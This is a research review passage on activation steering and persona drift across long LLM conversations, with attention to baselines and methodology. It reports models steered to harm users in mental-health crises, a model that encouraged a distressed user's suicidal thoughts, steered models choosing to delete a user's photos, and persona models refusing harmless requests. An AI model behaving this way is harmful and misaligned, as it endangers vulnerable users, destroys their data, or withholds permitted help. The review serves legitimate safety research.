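| Malicious system prompt, unsteered | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Malicious, uniform steering | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Malicious, target method | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Malicious, mirror method | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

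Herbster and colleagues then tested the settings they had chosen using these single replies in conversations where an unsteered copy of the same model played the user. For honesty, they ran 20 scenarios of five turns. In one, the assistant has published a live access key in a public code repository. The user asks about one concealed part of the failure in each turn and presses further if the assistant plays it down. For compassion, they ran 40 conversations of ten turns with a user who is emotionally overwhelmed.

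Over the five turns, all three methods restored honesty, kept the text coherent, and scored close to the honestly prompted model. In single replies, they had scored 16 to 31 points below it. The narrower gap does not necessarily mean that steering grew stronger, because a user who asks about each part of a failure one by one makes it harder for the model to leave something out.

All three methods also restored compassion over ten turns. The target and mirror methods remained coherent throughout, but uniform steering became less coherent as the conversation went on. Its single-turn coherence of 87 had passed the threshold of about 85 for choosing settings, so a setting can meet a coherence threshold on the first reply and still deteriorate by the tenth.

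Trait scores for a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, were also steadier in steered conversations than in unsteered ones. This model had to be steered at a different depth, halfway through the network, so the settings for Llama could not be reused unchanged.

### Measuring repetition

The three methods differed more clearly in repetition than in trait scores. Herbster and colleagues used two measures that compare a reply with earlier ones. The sentence reuse rate is the share of the reply's sentences whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with those of any sentence from an earlier turn. The cross-turn measure is the share of the reply's distinct four-word sequences that appeared in an earlier turn.

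Both measures rise as a conversation gets longer, even if the model's writing habits stay the same, because there is more earlier text to match. Suppose that a four-word sequence has a 2% chance of appearing in any given earlier reply, independently of the others. In the second turn there is one earlier reply, so the expected repetition is 2%. In the tenth turn there are nine, and it is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁹ ≈ 0.17

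or about 17%. A steered model that went from 2% to 17% would look as if it were getting stuck, when it was no more repetitive than before. The topic adds to the effect, since an assistant that answers five questions about the same access key will have to mention the key five times.

Herbster and colleagues therefore report unsteered conversations alongside the steered ones, and the relevant figure is the difference between the two at the same turn. Comparing each reply only with the previous one would also remove the effect of the growing pool of text, but it would miss a phrase repeated every third turn.

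Uniform steering produced the most repetition in both kinds of conversation and the mirror method the least, with the target method in between. In the honesty conversations, the mirror method produced about as much repetition as prompting the model to be honest.

A third measure counts repeated four-word sequences within a single reply, so a longer history does not automatically inflate it. In the compassion conversations, it rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn under uniform steering, rose modestly with the target method, and stayed level with the mirror method. In the honesty conversations, it stayed below 5% for all three. The rise under uniform steering is the best evidence in this study that a harmful side effect of steering grows over a conversation, although longer replies could also cause the rise by giving a phrase more chances to recur.

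The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. The mirror method had the lowest trait score for both honesty and compassion in single replies, but it produced the least repetition in both sets of conversations, so a researcher who chose a method by its single-turn trait score would have rejected it.

A likely reason is that uniform steering continues after the model's replies have become compassionate. Once the history contains several compassionate replies, fewer tokens should fall below the boundary, so the other two methods have less to correct. The activations fit this explanation, since they stayed far from the usual range for compassionate text at every turn under uniform steering but moved towards it under the other methods.

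### Behaviour in a game of deception

Herbster and colleagues also tested whether honesty steering changes what models achieve over many turns. In the multiplayer game *Among Us*, two impostors try to avoid detection by lying to the crew. When language models played every role, the crew won 49% of games. When the experimenters steered only the impostors towards honesty, the crew won 95% with the target method and 80% with the mirror method.

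They attribute the change to honesty rather than worse play because, they say, these two methods do not measurably reduce the model's abilities. Their own tests support this for the mirror method, which lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about three points. The target method lowered it by about 16 points when steering the same model towards honesty. Some of the 95% may therefore come from impostors that played badly, so the 80% is better evidence that steering can change behaviour throughout a long interaction.

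### Steering the history or only the reply

The conversations about honesty and compassion used steering on all tokens, including the conversation history. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the generated tokens in single replies, honesty on Llama reached 38 to 42, compared with 62 to 77 when they steered all tokens. Compassion reached 62 with every method, compared with 71 to 78 when they steered all tokens. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instructions before the model starts to write.

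The role vectors acted only on generated tokens, so they never had this advantage. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues list steering the prompt tokens among the changes that might make their method work on Llama. Their finding that steering does not slow the decline of a role applies only to steering generated tokens.

Once a conversation is under way, whether steering works can depend on which part of the text is steered. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, identified four sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-4B that bring back the default assistant during role-play, so that the model comments on how it would play the character instead of playing it. Three of the four still worked after the character had replied, which shows that they do more than garble the original role prompt. But they worked only if the steering covered at least part of a later user message,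 and steering the reply alone left the character in place.

The choice of which tokens to steer matters when a study extends a single-turn test to a longer conversation. Steering all tokens in the single-turn test includes the user's message. If the experimenter then steers only new replies in the longer conversation, perhaps to save computation by reusing the cache, a loss of effect could come from steering different tokens rather than from the number of turns.

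### Harm to users in distress

Researchers can also steer a model to behave worse in order to study harms that are hard to observe in real conversations. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) steered three models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters this way and measured how the models replied to people in a mental health crisis.

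The single-turn test used 2,044 messages, most about six kinds of crisis and the rest from a non-crisis group. Each model answered every message once. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 for safety, with a separate rubric for each kind of crisis. Steered models were significantly more harmful than unsteered ones in every category, and a second scoring scheme gave similar results.

For the longer test, Chia and colleagues split each of 112 messages into 20 one-sentence turns. The writer was in crisis in 62 of these conversations and not in the other 50. The model replied after every sentence, and the judge scored each reply separately. The steered models produced more harmful conversations than the unsteered ones, as in the single-turn test.

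Chia and colleagues describe the behaviour of their steered models as cumulative. This is a stronger claim than saying that harm persists, and their design makes it hard to establish. In the first sentence of a message, the writer may mention only that they cannot sleep, and the danger may not become clear until the second or third. A harmful model has little opportunity to do damage before then, so its safety score would fall early in the conversation even if its earlier replies had no influence on its later ones.

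If the harm accumulates, the gap between the steered and unsteered models should instead keep widening after the crisis is clear. The significance tests compare the two models at each of the 20 turns. A significant result at every turn would show that the harm lasts but not that it grows, because a constant gap of one point would pass as easily as one that grew from half a point to two.

The design does offer an unusually good control. Every conversation is a single message cut into pieces, so an experimenter can give the model the first ten sentences at once and score its one reply. The model then sees the same user text as in the tenth turn, but no earlier steered replies. If the tenth-turn reply is more harmful than this single reply, the interaction itself has added to the harm. Another version could keep the ten turns but replace the earlier replies with unsteered ones, which would isolate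 the effect of the steered text.

The scripted sentences also limit what the test can show about real harm. The user's next sentence is the same whether the last reply was kind or cruel, so the conversation cannot spiral in the way Chia and colleagues set out to study. Any accumulation would have to come from the model.

### Which single-turn findings lasted

The findings that can be followed from one reply into a long conversation fall out as follows:

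| Finding in single replies | Result in later turns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steering restores honesty and compassion | Restored over 5 and 10 turns | survived |
| Steering makes replies to people in crisis more harmful | Still more harmful in 20-turn conversations | survived; growth not established |
| A role vector improves on a role prompt, Qwen | Lead of 7.8 points falls to 2.2 | faded |
| A role vector improves on a role prompt, Llama | Lead of 7.6 points, then 11.1 | survived; evidence weak |
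| Steering alone roughly equals a role prompt, Qwen | 13.3 points ahead in the last five turns | may have grown |
| Uniform steering towards compassion is acceptably coherent | Coherence falls and repetition rises | did not survive |

Traits lasted better than text quality, as they did in the 20-turn experiment with Qwen3-8B. A possible explanation for both results is that the experimenter applies the steering afresh to every reply, so the push towards the trait does not wear off, while a clumsy or repetitive reply stays in the history for the model to imitate.

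The role vector on Qwen is the exception, since it lost its advantage over the prompt even though steering continued. Its strength of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for steering alone, may have been too low to matter once the history was long. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did not test whether raising the strength during the conversation would preserve the advantage. Doing so could bring back the loss of coherence that led them to keep it low.

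A developer who plans to leave steering on can reasonably judge from the first reply whether the trait will appear, but that reply is a poor guide to how strongly the model can be steered. Choosing the strength based on the tenth or twentieth reply would be safer, with an unsteered conversation of the same length for comparison. The comparison is necessary because Qwen's role score also fell when the role came from a prompt alone.

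## How personas shift in long conversations without steering

A model's character can change over a conversation even without steering, so the unsteered baseline in a steering test can change too. Suppose a steered model's flattery score rises from 30 out of 100 in the first turn to 50 in the tenth, while the same model without steering rises from 10 to 28. The gap between them grows only from 20 points to 22, so most of the steered model's increase comes from the conversation. A researcher who compared the tenth steered reply with the first unsteered one would report an effect of 40 points rather than 22.

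### Instruction drift between two chatbots

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this shift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of the same chatbot each its own system prompt and had them talk to each other for eight turns. For example, one copy might be told to answer only in French and the other to be full of joy.

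To test a copy at a given turn, they went back to that point in the finished conversation, replaced the partner's message with a fixed probe question, and had the model answer again. For the French speaker, the probe question was what it does in London as a tourist, and a language detector scored the reply. They left the probe and its answer out of the conversation, so testing didn't affect later turns. Because the question is the same at every turn, any change in the average score must come from the conversation history.

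In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the tested copy gradually stopped following its system prompt. It also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. The drift also appeared when the partner had no system prompt, so the partner's instructions were not the main cause.

Li and colleagues hypothesize that the persona drifts because the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation goes on. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. If the head had spread its attention evenly over the growing text, the share would have fallen smoothly, including within replies. The drop in attention and the drift happen together, but this doesn't show that one causes the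 other.

One experiment forced the model to attend more to the system prompt by raising the prompt's share of attention, π, to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.09 becomes 0.30. This reduced the drift, but so did repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. When the two methods lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam by a similar amount, the attention method worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later.

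The models in that study are now several generations old, but newer ones still lose track of instructions. In *One Battle After Another* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn instruction following, the differences between models became clearer as conversations got longer. GPT-5 had the highest stability score, at 66.40%.

A partner can also shift a model's behaviour without having any unusual instructions to pass on. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between unsteered models on 20 controversial topics and compared embeddings of the replies. When a model debated a copy of itself, the embeddings of its final replies ended up in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. The same pattern appeared when both speakers had neutral roles instead of opposing sides.

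When two different models debated, they tended to move towards each other's regions, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The baseline for a conversation therefore depends on both speakers. If the model playing the user differs between the steered and unsteered runs, a researcher can mistake its influence for an effect of steering.

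### Drift along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues gave their three models no system prompt, so any drift was away from the default assistant. They ran conversations in four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations, and philosophical discussions about AI. For each domain, they wrote five user profiles and had Kimi K2 generate 20 topics per profile, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns.

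Lu and colleagues had three frontier models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, play the user in separate conversations so that the results would not depend on one model's behavior. A person checked that the transcripts read naturally. For each turn, the researchers averaged the tested model's activations over all conversations and projected the average onto the Assistant Axis.

In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy and philosophy conversations, they moved a long way towards the role-playing end. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, although none of the users was trying to jailbreak the model. In a separate case study, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant persona while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

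The averages could misstate how far individual conversations move. Some conversations ended before turn 15, and the average at each turn includes only the conversations that reached that turn, with a minimum of ten conversations. If conversations that stay close to the default tend to end sooner, the average will drift even if no single conversation does. Plotting only the conversations that ran for all 15 turns would rule this out.

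Several of the long steering experiments used the kind of conversation in which an unsteered model's persona shifts most. Herbster and colleagues tested compassion with emotionally overwhelmed users, and Chia and colleagues tested harm with people in crisis. An unsteered comparison matters more in these experiments than in a test on coding questions, where the default assistant persona hardly shifts.

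### How much the latest message explains

To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues converted each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients, to predict two things from about 15,000 messages per model. One was the position of the next reply on the axis, and the other was how far that reply had moved from the previous one:

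position: pₜ

change: Δₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

The latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the model's position but about 10% of the variance in the change in position. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position.

They also grouped the messages by meaning to see which kinds went with each end of the axis. Replies stayed close to the default after technical questions, practical how-to questions, editing requests and requests for limited tasks. Replies were furthest from the default when users pushed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience feels like, requested a particular author's voice, or revealed that they were emotionally vulnerable. The request for an author's voice comes from the writing domain, so a single message can move the model even in a domain where replies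 barely drift on average.

These results are the best evidence that one well-chosen message can replace a whole conversation. If they hold generally, a researcher could send the model only the tenth message of a therapy conversation and get a reply about as far from the default as the original tenth reply, without generating the nine earlier replies.

The low R² for the change adds little support for this idea, because a model could produce it even if earlier turns had no direct effect on it. In that case, the change would still depend on both the latest message and the one before it, but the regression uses only the latest. If the latest message accounted for 65% of the variation in position and the rest were noise, it would explain about 32% of the variation in the change when successive messages were unrelated. Messages in the same conversation are usually similar, which lowers this figure.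 It falls to 10% if the positions predicted from successive messages have a correlation of 0.56. A model whose persona changes slowly from turn to turn could also produce the observed result.

The high R² for position may reflect differences between domains. Coding messages look very different from therapy messages, and the models end up in different positions in the two domains, so a regression could predict position fairly well from the domain alone. Running the regression separately within each domain would show how much the individual message adds to the prediction.

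Lu and colleagues point out that the message also depends on the conversation. One of their examples is a user who accuses the model of "still hedging", which makes sense only if the model has hedged before. The embedding of that message contains information about the earlier replies, so part of the message's estimated effect in the regression comes from the conversation history.

Sending the late messages in new conversations would test the idea directly. If the replies show the same persona as the originals, the message alone is enough to produce the shift. If they are closer to the default persona, the difference is the effect of the conversation history.

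### The same question after a hundred turns

In *Persistent Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) kept the last message the same and changed the conversation before it. They gave seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and several sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, a system prompt to play one of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat or HAL 9000. They also ran every test without a persona.

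Their method, dialogue conditioning, avoids having to run a separate long conversation for every test question. They first generate one dialogue of more than 100 turns for a given model and persona, then cut it off at ten evenly spaced points. For a dialogue of t turns, the i-th cut comes after

kᵢ = ⌊i · t / 9⌋ turns, for i = 0, 1, …, 9

With 102 turns, the cuts come after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 turns. Each shortened dialogue serves as the history for every question in a standard test set, so each question gets ten replies, one per cut. The result at 0 turns is the ordinary single-turn score. The answers are not added to the dialogue, so one question can't affect the next.

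The dialogues were of two kinds. In the interview dialogues, the user asked the character about itself, for example where it grew up. In the task dialogues, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day trip to Lyon. Luz de Araujo and colleagues fixed the user's messages in advance and used the same ones for every model, in two different orders. The results, averaged over models and personas, were:

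| Measure | Interview dialogues | Task dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in character during the dialogue | fell | fell more |
| Answers to questions about the character | got worse | got worse |
| Answers to general instructions | improved towards the no-persona level | improved, then got worse |
| Following precise constraints on the answer | no clear trend | declined |
| Refusing unsafe requests | rose | rose |
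| Refusing harmless requests | rose | no similar rise |

As the dialogues went on, models with a persona became more like the same models without one. On a personality test, their scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the no-persona version. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also searched for word patterns that distinguish replies with a persona from replies without one, and found 41% fewer after the full dialogues than with no dialogue history. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

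This explains the safety results. With no earlier conversation, models playing a character answered more unsafe requests than the same models without a persona, and also refused more harmless ones. As the persona faded, they refused more of the unsafe requests. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about how to kill someone painfully when it was the first message, but refused after 102 turns of interview. The same model, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first helped with a harmless request about staging a massacre for a television show, but later refused it.

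A single-turn test of these personas would therefore overstate how unsafe they are later in a conversation. In Lu and colleagues' therapy and philosophy conversations, a single-turn test would understate the risk, because a model that drifts away from the assistant persona becomes more likely to give harmful answers. The two studies are compatible if a model's persona depends on the content of the conversation. Requests for practical help kept Lu and colleagues' models close to the default assistant, and the same kind of request made Luz de Araujo and colleagues' models lose their characters faster. Luz de Araujo and colleagues still found a difference between the two kinds of dialogue after controlling for the number of tokens.

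These results also show that one message can't fully replace the conversation history, because the answers changed even though the system prompt and test question stayed the same. This doesn't contradict the high R² in Lu and colleagues' regression. The share of variation that a message explains depends on how much the messages vary, and the messages in that regression ranged from code reviews to emotional disclosures. When every reply answers the same question, the message can't explain any of the variation.

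Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that their 100-turn dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. The results after 11 and 22 turns are therefore more relevant to ordinary use than those after 102. The users also never responded to what the model said, so the dialogues leave out any drift that comes from the two speakers influencing each other.

### Joining the turns into one message

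A long conversation usually contains more information than a single message, and that information arrives over several turns with the model's replies in between. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, separated the effects of these two differences with a control that joins the contents of the conversation into one message. They tested how well models complete tasks rather than how well they maintain a persona, but the control would work for either.

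The tasks came from existing benchmarks, with each instruction split into pieces. In one maths problem, the user first asks about a friend's profit on a house, then reveals the purchase price, the repair costs and the increase in value one at a time. Each task came in three versions: the original instruction, the pieces spread over several turns, and all the pieces as a bulleted list in a single message.

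The difference between the original and the joined message shows the effect of rewording the instruction. The difference between the joined message and the conversation shows the effect of spreading the same content over turns. GPT-4.1's scores out of 100 were:

| Task | Original instruction | Joined message | Spread over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
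| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the 15 models kept 95.1% of their original performance when the pieces were joined into one message, but lost an average of 39% when the pieces were spread over several turns. Rewording explains only about five percentage points of that loss. The scoring also favoured the conversations, because the model could try an answer at every turn and received credit for its best one.

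Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared the 90th percentile of the scores with the 10th. When they spread the instruction over several turns, the 90th percentile fell by about 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled. In a smaller experiment with complex instructions, GPT-4o's gap grew from 19 points with one message to 49 with only two.

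Another test by Laban and colleagues bears on whether one message can replace a history. After revealing all the pieces, the user told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, listed every piece again and asked for another attempt. This last message contained everything in the joined message. Performance improved but stayed below what the model achieved with the joined message alone, so the earlier turns still had an effect. They found that models often guess at missing details, answer too early, and then rely too much on those answers.

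Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but dispute the explanation. They argue that the models can still do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants, and they report that a method for correcting this misunderstanding recovers much of the lost performance. Either explanation would be a reason to run the joined-message control, since both attribute the drop to the interaction rather than to the content of the task.

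Newer models have the same problem to a slightly lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33% in an update by Laban's team. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes the 33% as relative to the joined message, whereas the 39% is relative to the original instruction. Relative to the joined message, the earlier drop would be about 36%.

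The control that could test whether harm accumulates in Chia and colleagues' crisis conversations could also test persona drift. An experimenter would send all the user's messages from one of Lu and colleagues' therapy conversations at once, then compare the reply's position on the Assistant Axis with that of the last reply in the original conversation.

### Repeating the persona instructions

If a persona fades because the system prompt loses influence, repeating the prompt should help. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested what to repeat and when. They had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, or 14 turns.

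After every two turns, four language models rated the latest messages on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. Without intervention, the average total fell from 27.5 after the second turn to 7.6 at the end, so the student lost most of the visible symptoms within one conversation of ordinary length.

In the other conditions, the experimenters added a message that the model saw only while writing its next reply. It contained either the full persona prompt, a two-sentence reminder to follow that prompt, or new instructions about particular symptoms. Some conversations received the message on a fixed schedule of three times. In others, it appeared whenever the symptom score had moved too far from its starting value. The reduction in the last column refers to how fast the score declined after the fourth turn, when the interventions could begin:

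| Message and timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instructions about symptoms, when the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

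Intervening when the score moved was not significantly better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule, even though it led to more interventions (a median of four or five instead of three). Repeating the full persona worked better than the short reminder when Leins and colleagues combined all the data, but the difference was not significant for either level of ADHD alone.

The benefit of a repeated prompt may not last long. Under the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.82 points from one rating to the next when the full persona prompt appeared between them, and fell by 5.19 when it didn't. Part of that difference comes from the steep early decline, before any intervention. But the last rating covers only two of the student's replies, and under the fixed schedule one of them came directly after a repeated prompt, so the final scores in the table probably overstate how much of the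 persona would remain a few turns later.

The 87% reduction is impressive, but the instructions and the scoring relied on the same 18 symptoms. A language model wrote the instructions after seeing which symptoms had become too weak or too strong, and the judges then scored the student on those symptoms. The instructions could raise the score by telling the model which symptoms to display, without making the rest of the character more consistent. The conversations should also be rated on traits that the instructions never mention, to test whether the improvement is more general.

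The fall in the control conversations also has more than one possible explanation. A student who has already described losing their homework has little reason to mention it again, so a judge shown only the latest messages will record fewer symptoms. Leins and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models still answered direct questions in character after the same behaviour had faded from their spontaneous conversation.

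Probe questions would help to distinguish a change of topic from a change of persona. *SPASM* (2026), a framework for generating conversations with stable personas, asks a character the same questions before the conversation and again at several points during it. It measures drift as the distance between the embeddings of the answers:

Driftₜ = 1 − cos(emb(rₜ), emb(r₀))

where r₀ is the answer before the conversation and rₜ is the answer at turn t. The measure doesn't show which way the persona has moved, and some of the distance comes from ordinary variation in wording, which an experimenter could estimate by asking each question twice at the start. Asking the student with ADHD about concentration and homework at every rating, outside the main conversation as Li and colleagues did, would show whether the persona had gone or the subject had just not come up.

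## What the comparison condition must hold fixed

A steered conversation may turn out differently from an unsteered one for reasons other than the steering vector's direction. The steered run may have had a shorter prompt or a different conversation history, or any vector of the same size might have had the same effect. Each possibility needs its own comparison condition, and several studies would have reached a different conclusion without one.

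### The same procedure without the vector

Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, tested whether steering can replace a writing task. Psychologists often have participants write about an emotional event to put them in a certain state before they answer questions. Fan had Llama-3.1-8B do the same while playing 100 real survey participants from written profiles. The model wrote about an event in which the person either had no control or was in control, then rated feelings such as fatigue on a 7-point scale. In a second version, Fan replaced the writing task with a steering vector built from essays that human participants had written on the same two subjects.

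Fan also ran the second version without any vector, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the vector from the effect of dropping the task. The average fatigue ratings were:

| Writing task | Vector | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Being in control | none | 2.21 |
| Lacking control | none | 2.64 |
| None | none | 2.65 |
| None | lack of control, lowest strength | 3.59 |
| None | being in control | 2.55 |

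A researcher without the third row would compare the lack-of-control vector with the model that wrote about being in control, and report that steering raised fatigue by 1.38 points. The third row splits that figure in two:

effect of the changed procedure = 2.65 − 2.21 = 0.44

effect of the vector = 3.59 − 2.65 = 0.94

About a third of the apparent steering effect comes from dropping the writing task. Fan gives the procedure's effect as d_z = 0.75, the mean within-persona difference divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Dropping the task raised fatigue as much as writing about a loss of control did.

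The missing baseline would change the sign of the result for the opposite vector. Steering towards being in control appears to raise fatigue by 0.34 points compared with the model that wrote about being in control, but it lowers fatigue by 0.10 compared with the unsteered model that wrote nothing. The 0.10 difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

The changed procedure can also make steering look like a good substitute for the task. In an experiment on gratitude, the model rated its elevation (feeling uplifted by other people's goodness) at 3.70 after writing about gratitude and at 3.73 with the weakest gratitude vector. But it rated its elevation at 3.12 after writing about a morning routine and at 3.51 with no writing and no vector. Elevation under steering was therefore 0.61 points higher than after the morning-routine task, but 0.39 of that difference came from the changed procedure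 and only 0.22 from the vector.

Fan can't tell which part of the procedure matters, because dropping the essay also shortened the prompt, removed some questions and changed the answer format. The fatigue questions refer to "recalling and describing the event", which makes little sense when the model has described nothing. Fan suggests adding a neutral writing task to separate these causes.

The same subtraction separates a persona's effect from the effect of an extra turn. In an invented example, a model gives flattering answers to 10% of questions asked on their own, 16% after a neutral exchange, and 30% after an exchange in which it plays a flatterer. Playing the flatterer accounts for 14 points of the 20-point increase, and having any earlier exchange accounts for the other 6. The neutral exchange should be about as long as the persona exchange and use the same format.

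### Random directions of the same size

A matched baseline shows the effect of adding the vector, but any vector of that size might produce some of the same effect. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) built a vector from the difference between sentences about painful situations and sentences about other things, such as fear, anger and ordinary events. They first had to fine-tune three Qwen 2.5 models, which otherwise answered that an AI feels no pain and did not engage with the task. They then added the vector while each model chose between two buttons.

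In most of the nine pairs, the prompt described one button as relieving the model's pain, sometimes at a cost to the user. There were four arms. Two used the pain vector, one used a random vector of the same length, and one had no steering. The two pain arms were identical until the first press, so Tagliabue and colleagues pooled them, which gave 808 first choices per model and pair before they excluded malformed replies. These are the percentages of relief presses for the 72-billion-parameter model:

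| Relief button and its alternative | No steering | Random vector | Pain vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief, or a switch that does nothing | 100.0 | 74.1 | 76.5 |
| Relief, or a better answer for the user | 2.7 | 28.4 | 40.9 |
| Relief that deletes the user's photos, or a switch that does nothing | 0.0 | 32.9 | 70.8 |

In the first row, the random vector lowers the rate slightly more than the pain vector does, so none of the fall is specific to pain. In the second row, the random vector produces 25.7 points of the 38.2-point rise. Without the random vector, the first row would suggest that the pain vector makes relief less attractive, and the second that it makes relief much more attractive.

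Both random-vector figures are close to what would happen if the disturbance turned about half of the choices into coin flips, which would lower a rate of 100% to 75% and raise one of 2.7% to about 26%. No single share of coin flips would produce both the pain vector's 76.5% and its 40.9%, and coin flips alone could not raise a rate from zero to 70.8%. The third row is therefore the best evidence in the table of an effect specific to the pain vector.

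A test of easy questions supports the idea that steering damaged the 72B model. The test had 130 two-option questions, each asked with the options in both orders. The model answered all of them correctly without steering, but only 76.5% correctly with the pain vector. The 32B model still answered 99.6% correctly, so its choices are easier to interpret. It pressed the photo-deleting button in 54.7% of first choices under the pain vector, 15.3% under the random vector, and none without steering.

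Running many trials with one random vector measures that vector's effect precisely, but not how much random vectors differ from one another. Tagliabue and colleagues later tested 100 more random vectors on the 32B model. On the five relief buttons that cause harm, the model chose the harmful option in 44% of cases under the pain vector and 22% under the median random vector. The original random vector had averaged about 23% on the same buttons, so it was a fair choice.

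The spread of the random directions matters more here than their median. Averaged over the five buttons, 22 of the 100 random directions matched or exceeded the pain vector. Another random direction would rank at least as high as the pain vector did about 23% of the time (23/101). On the photo button alone, the pain vector ranked above 95 of the 100 (p ≈ 0.06). Against the single random vector, the individual buttons had given p-values between 0.019 and less than 0.0001. Tagliabue and colleagues credit Dillon Plunkett, who shared an analysis of random directions, with prompting the check against 100 directions.

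A random direction usually doesn't correspond to a particular concept, so a researcher who wants to attribute an effect to one concept also needs to test vectors for related concepts. On a version of the photo button that promised no relief, the 32B model chose deletion 75% of the time under the pain vector, 59% under a sadness vector, 13% under a random one and 3% under a fear vector. When the alternative to deletion was turning on a lamp instead of doing nothing, the model chose deletion 83% of the time under the pain vector and 10% under the sadness vector. The first comparison alone would have suggested that pain and sadness have similar effects.

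Researchers can also compare random directions with each other to check whether a test can distinguish between directions. One exploratory test steered the model with the pain vector and a random vector at the same time and gave it two unlabelled buttons, each of which removed one of the vectors. The model didn't remove the pain vector more often than the random one. But its preference for one button over the other was just as large when both vectors were random, so this design could not have detected a preference for removing the pain vector.

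### Turning the vector off after a choice

In the first version of the paper, dated 12 September 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues treated the second press as evidence that the models were seeking relief. Pressing the relief button removed the vector in one of the two pain arms and did nothing in the other, the sham arm. The 72B model pressed the photo-deleting button again in 34.2% of cases after the vector was removed and in 90.6% of cases in the sham arm. Tagliabue and colleagues compared this with patients on a placebo, who ask for more painkillers than patients on an effective drug.

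But removing the vector also restores the unsteered model, which never chose to delete the photos. Results from the button that offered relief with no drawback support this simpler explanation. An unsteered 72B model always pressed that button, and the steered model pressed it again in 98.7% of cases after real removal and 95.7% in the sham arm.

In a later version of the paper, Tagliabue and colleagues ran both arms with a random vector. The gap between sham and real removal was 52 points under the random vector and 58 under the pain vector, so at most a small part of it is specific to pain. They now conclude that the gap reflects whether steering is on. They also found that the 32B model chose the photo button at least as often when no relief was promised (75%) as when relief was promised (55%). Three outside groups reanalysed or replicated the first version, and one, Allchin and colleagues,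 independently reached the same conclusion. None of the replications has been peer-reviewed.

The baseline also affected another claim, that the pain vector seemed almost unrelated to fear and negative emotion. Its cosine similarities with them were only 0.12 and 0.21, largely because it was built by subtracting the average of control sentences that include fear and anger. When Tagliabue and colleagues built every vector against neutral sentences instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

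In the four-cell notation, real removal gives an SU conversation and the sham gives SS. The 34.2% after real removal may not be carry-over, even though the unsteered model never deleted the photos on its first choice. This figure counts only conversations in which the model had already pressed the button once, and that press is in the history, so the model could be repeating itself. The missing comparison is an unsteered conversation with the same press written into its history.

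For the third choice, Tagliabue and colleagues tested repetition more directly by swapping the two buttons' descriptions and telling the model. The 32B model switched buttons to keep the same description in 78.1% of eligible trials, but the 72B model kept choosing the same button name in 80.6%. For the 72B model, they therefore interpret only the first choice after a press. Changing the labels or their order in the second turn provides the same check in a two-turn test with fixed answer options.

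### Opposite cases

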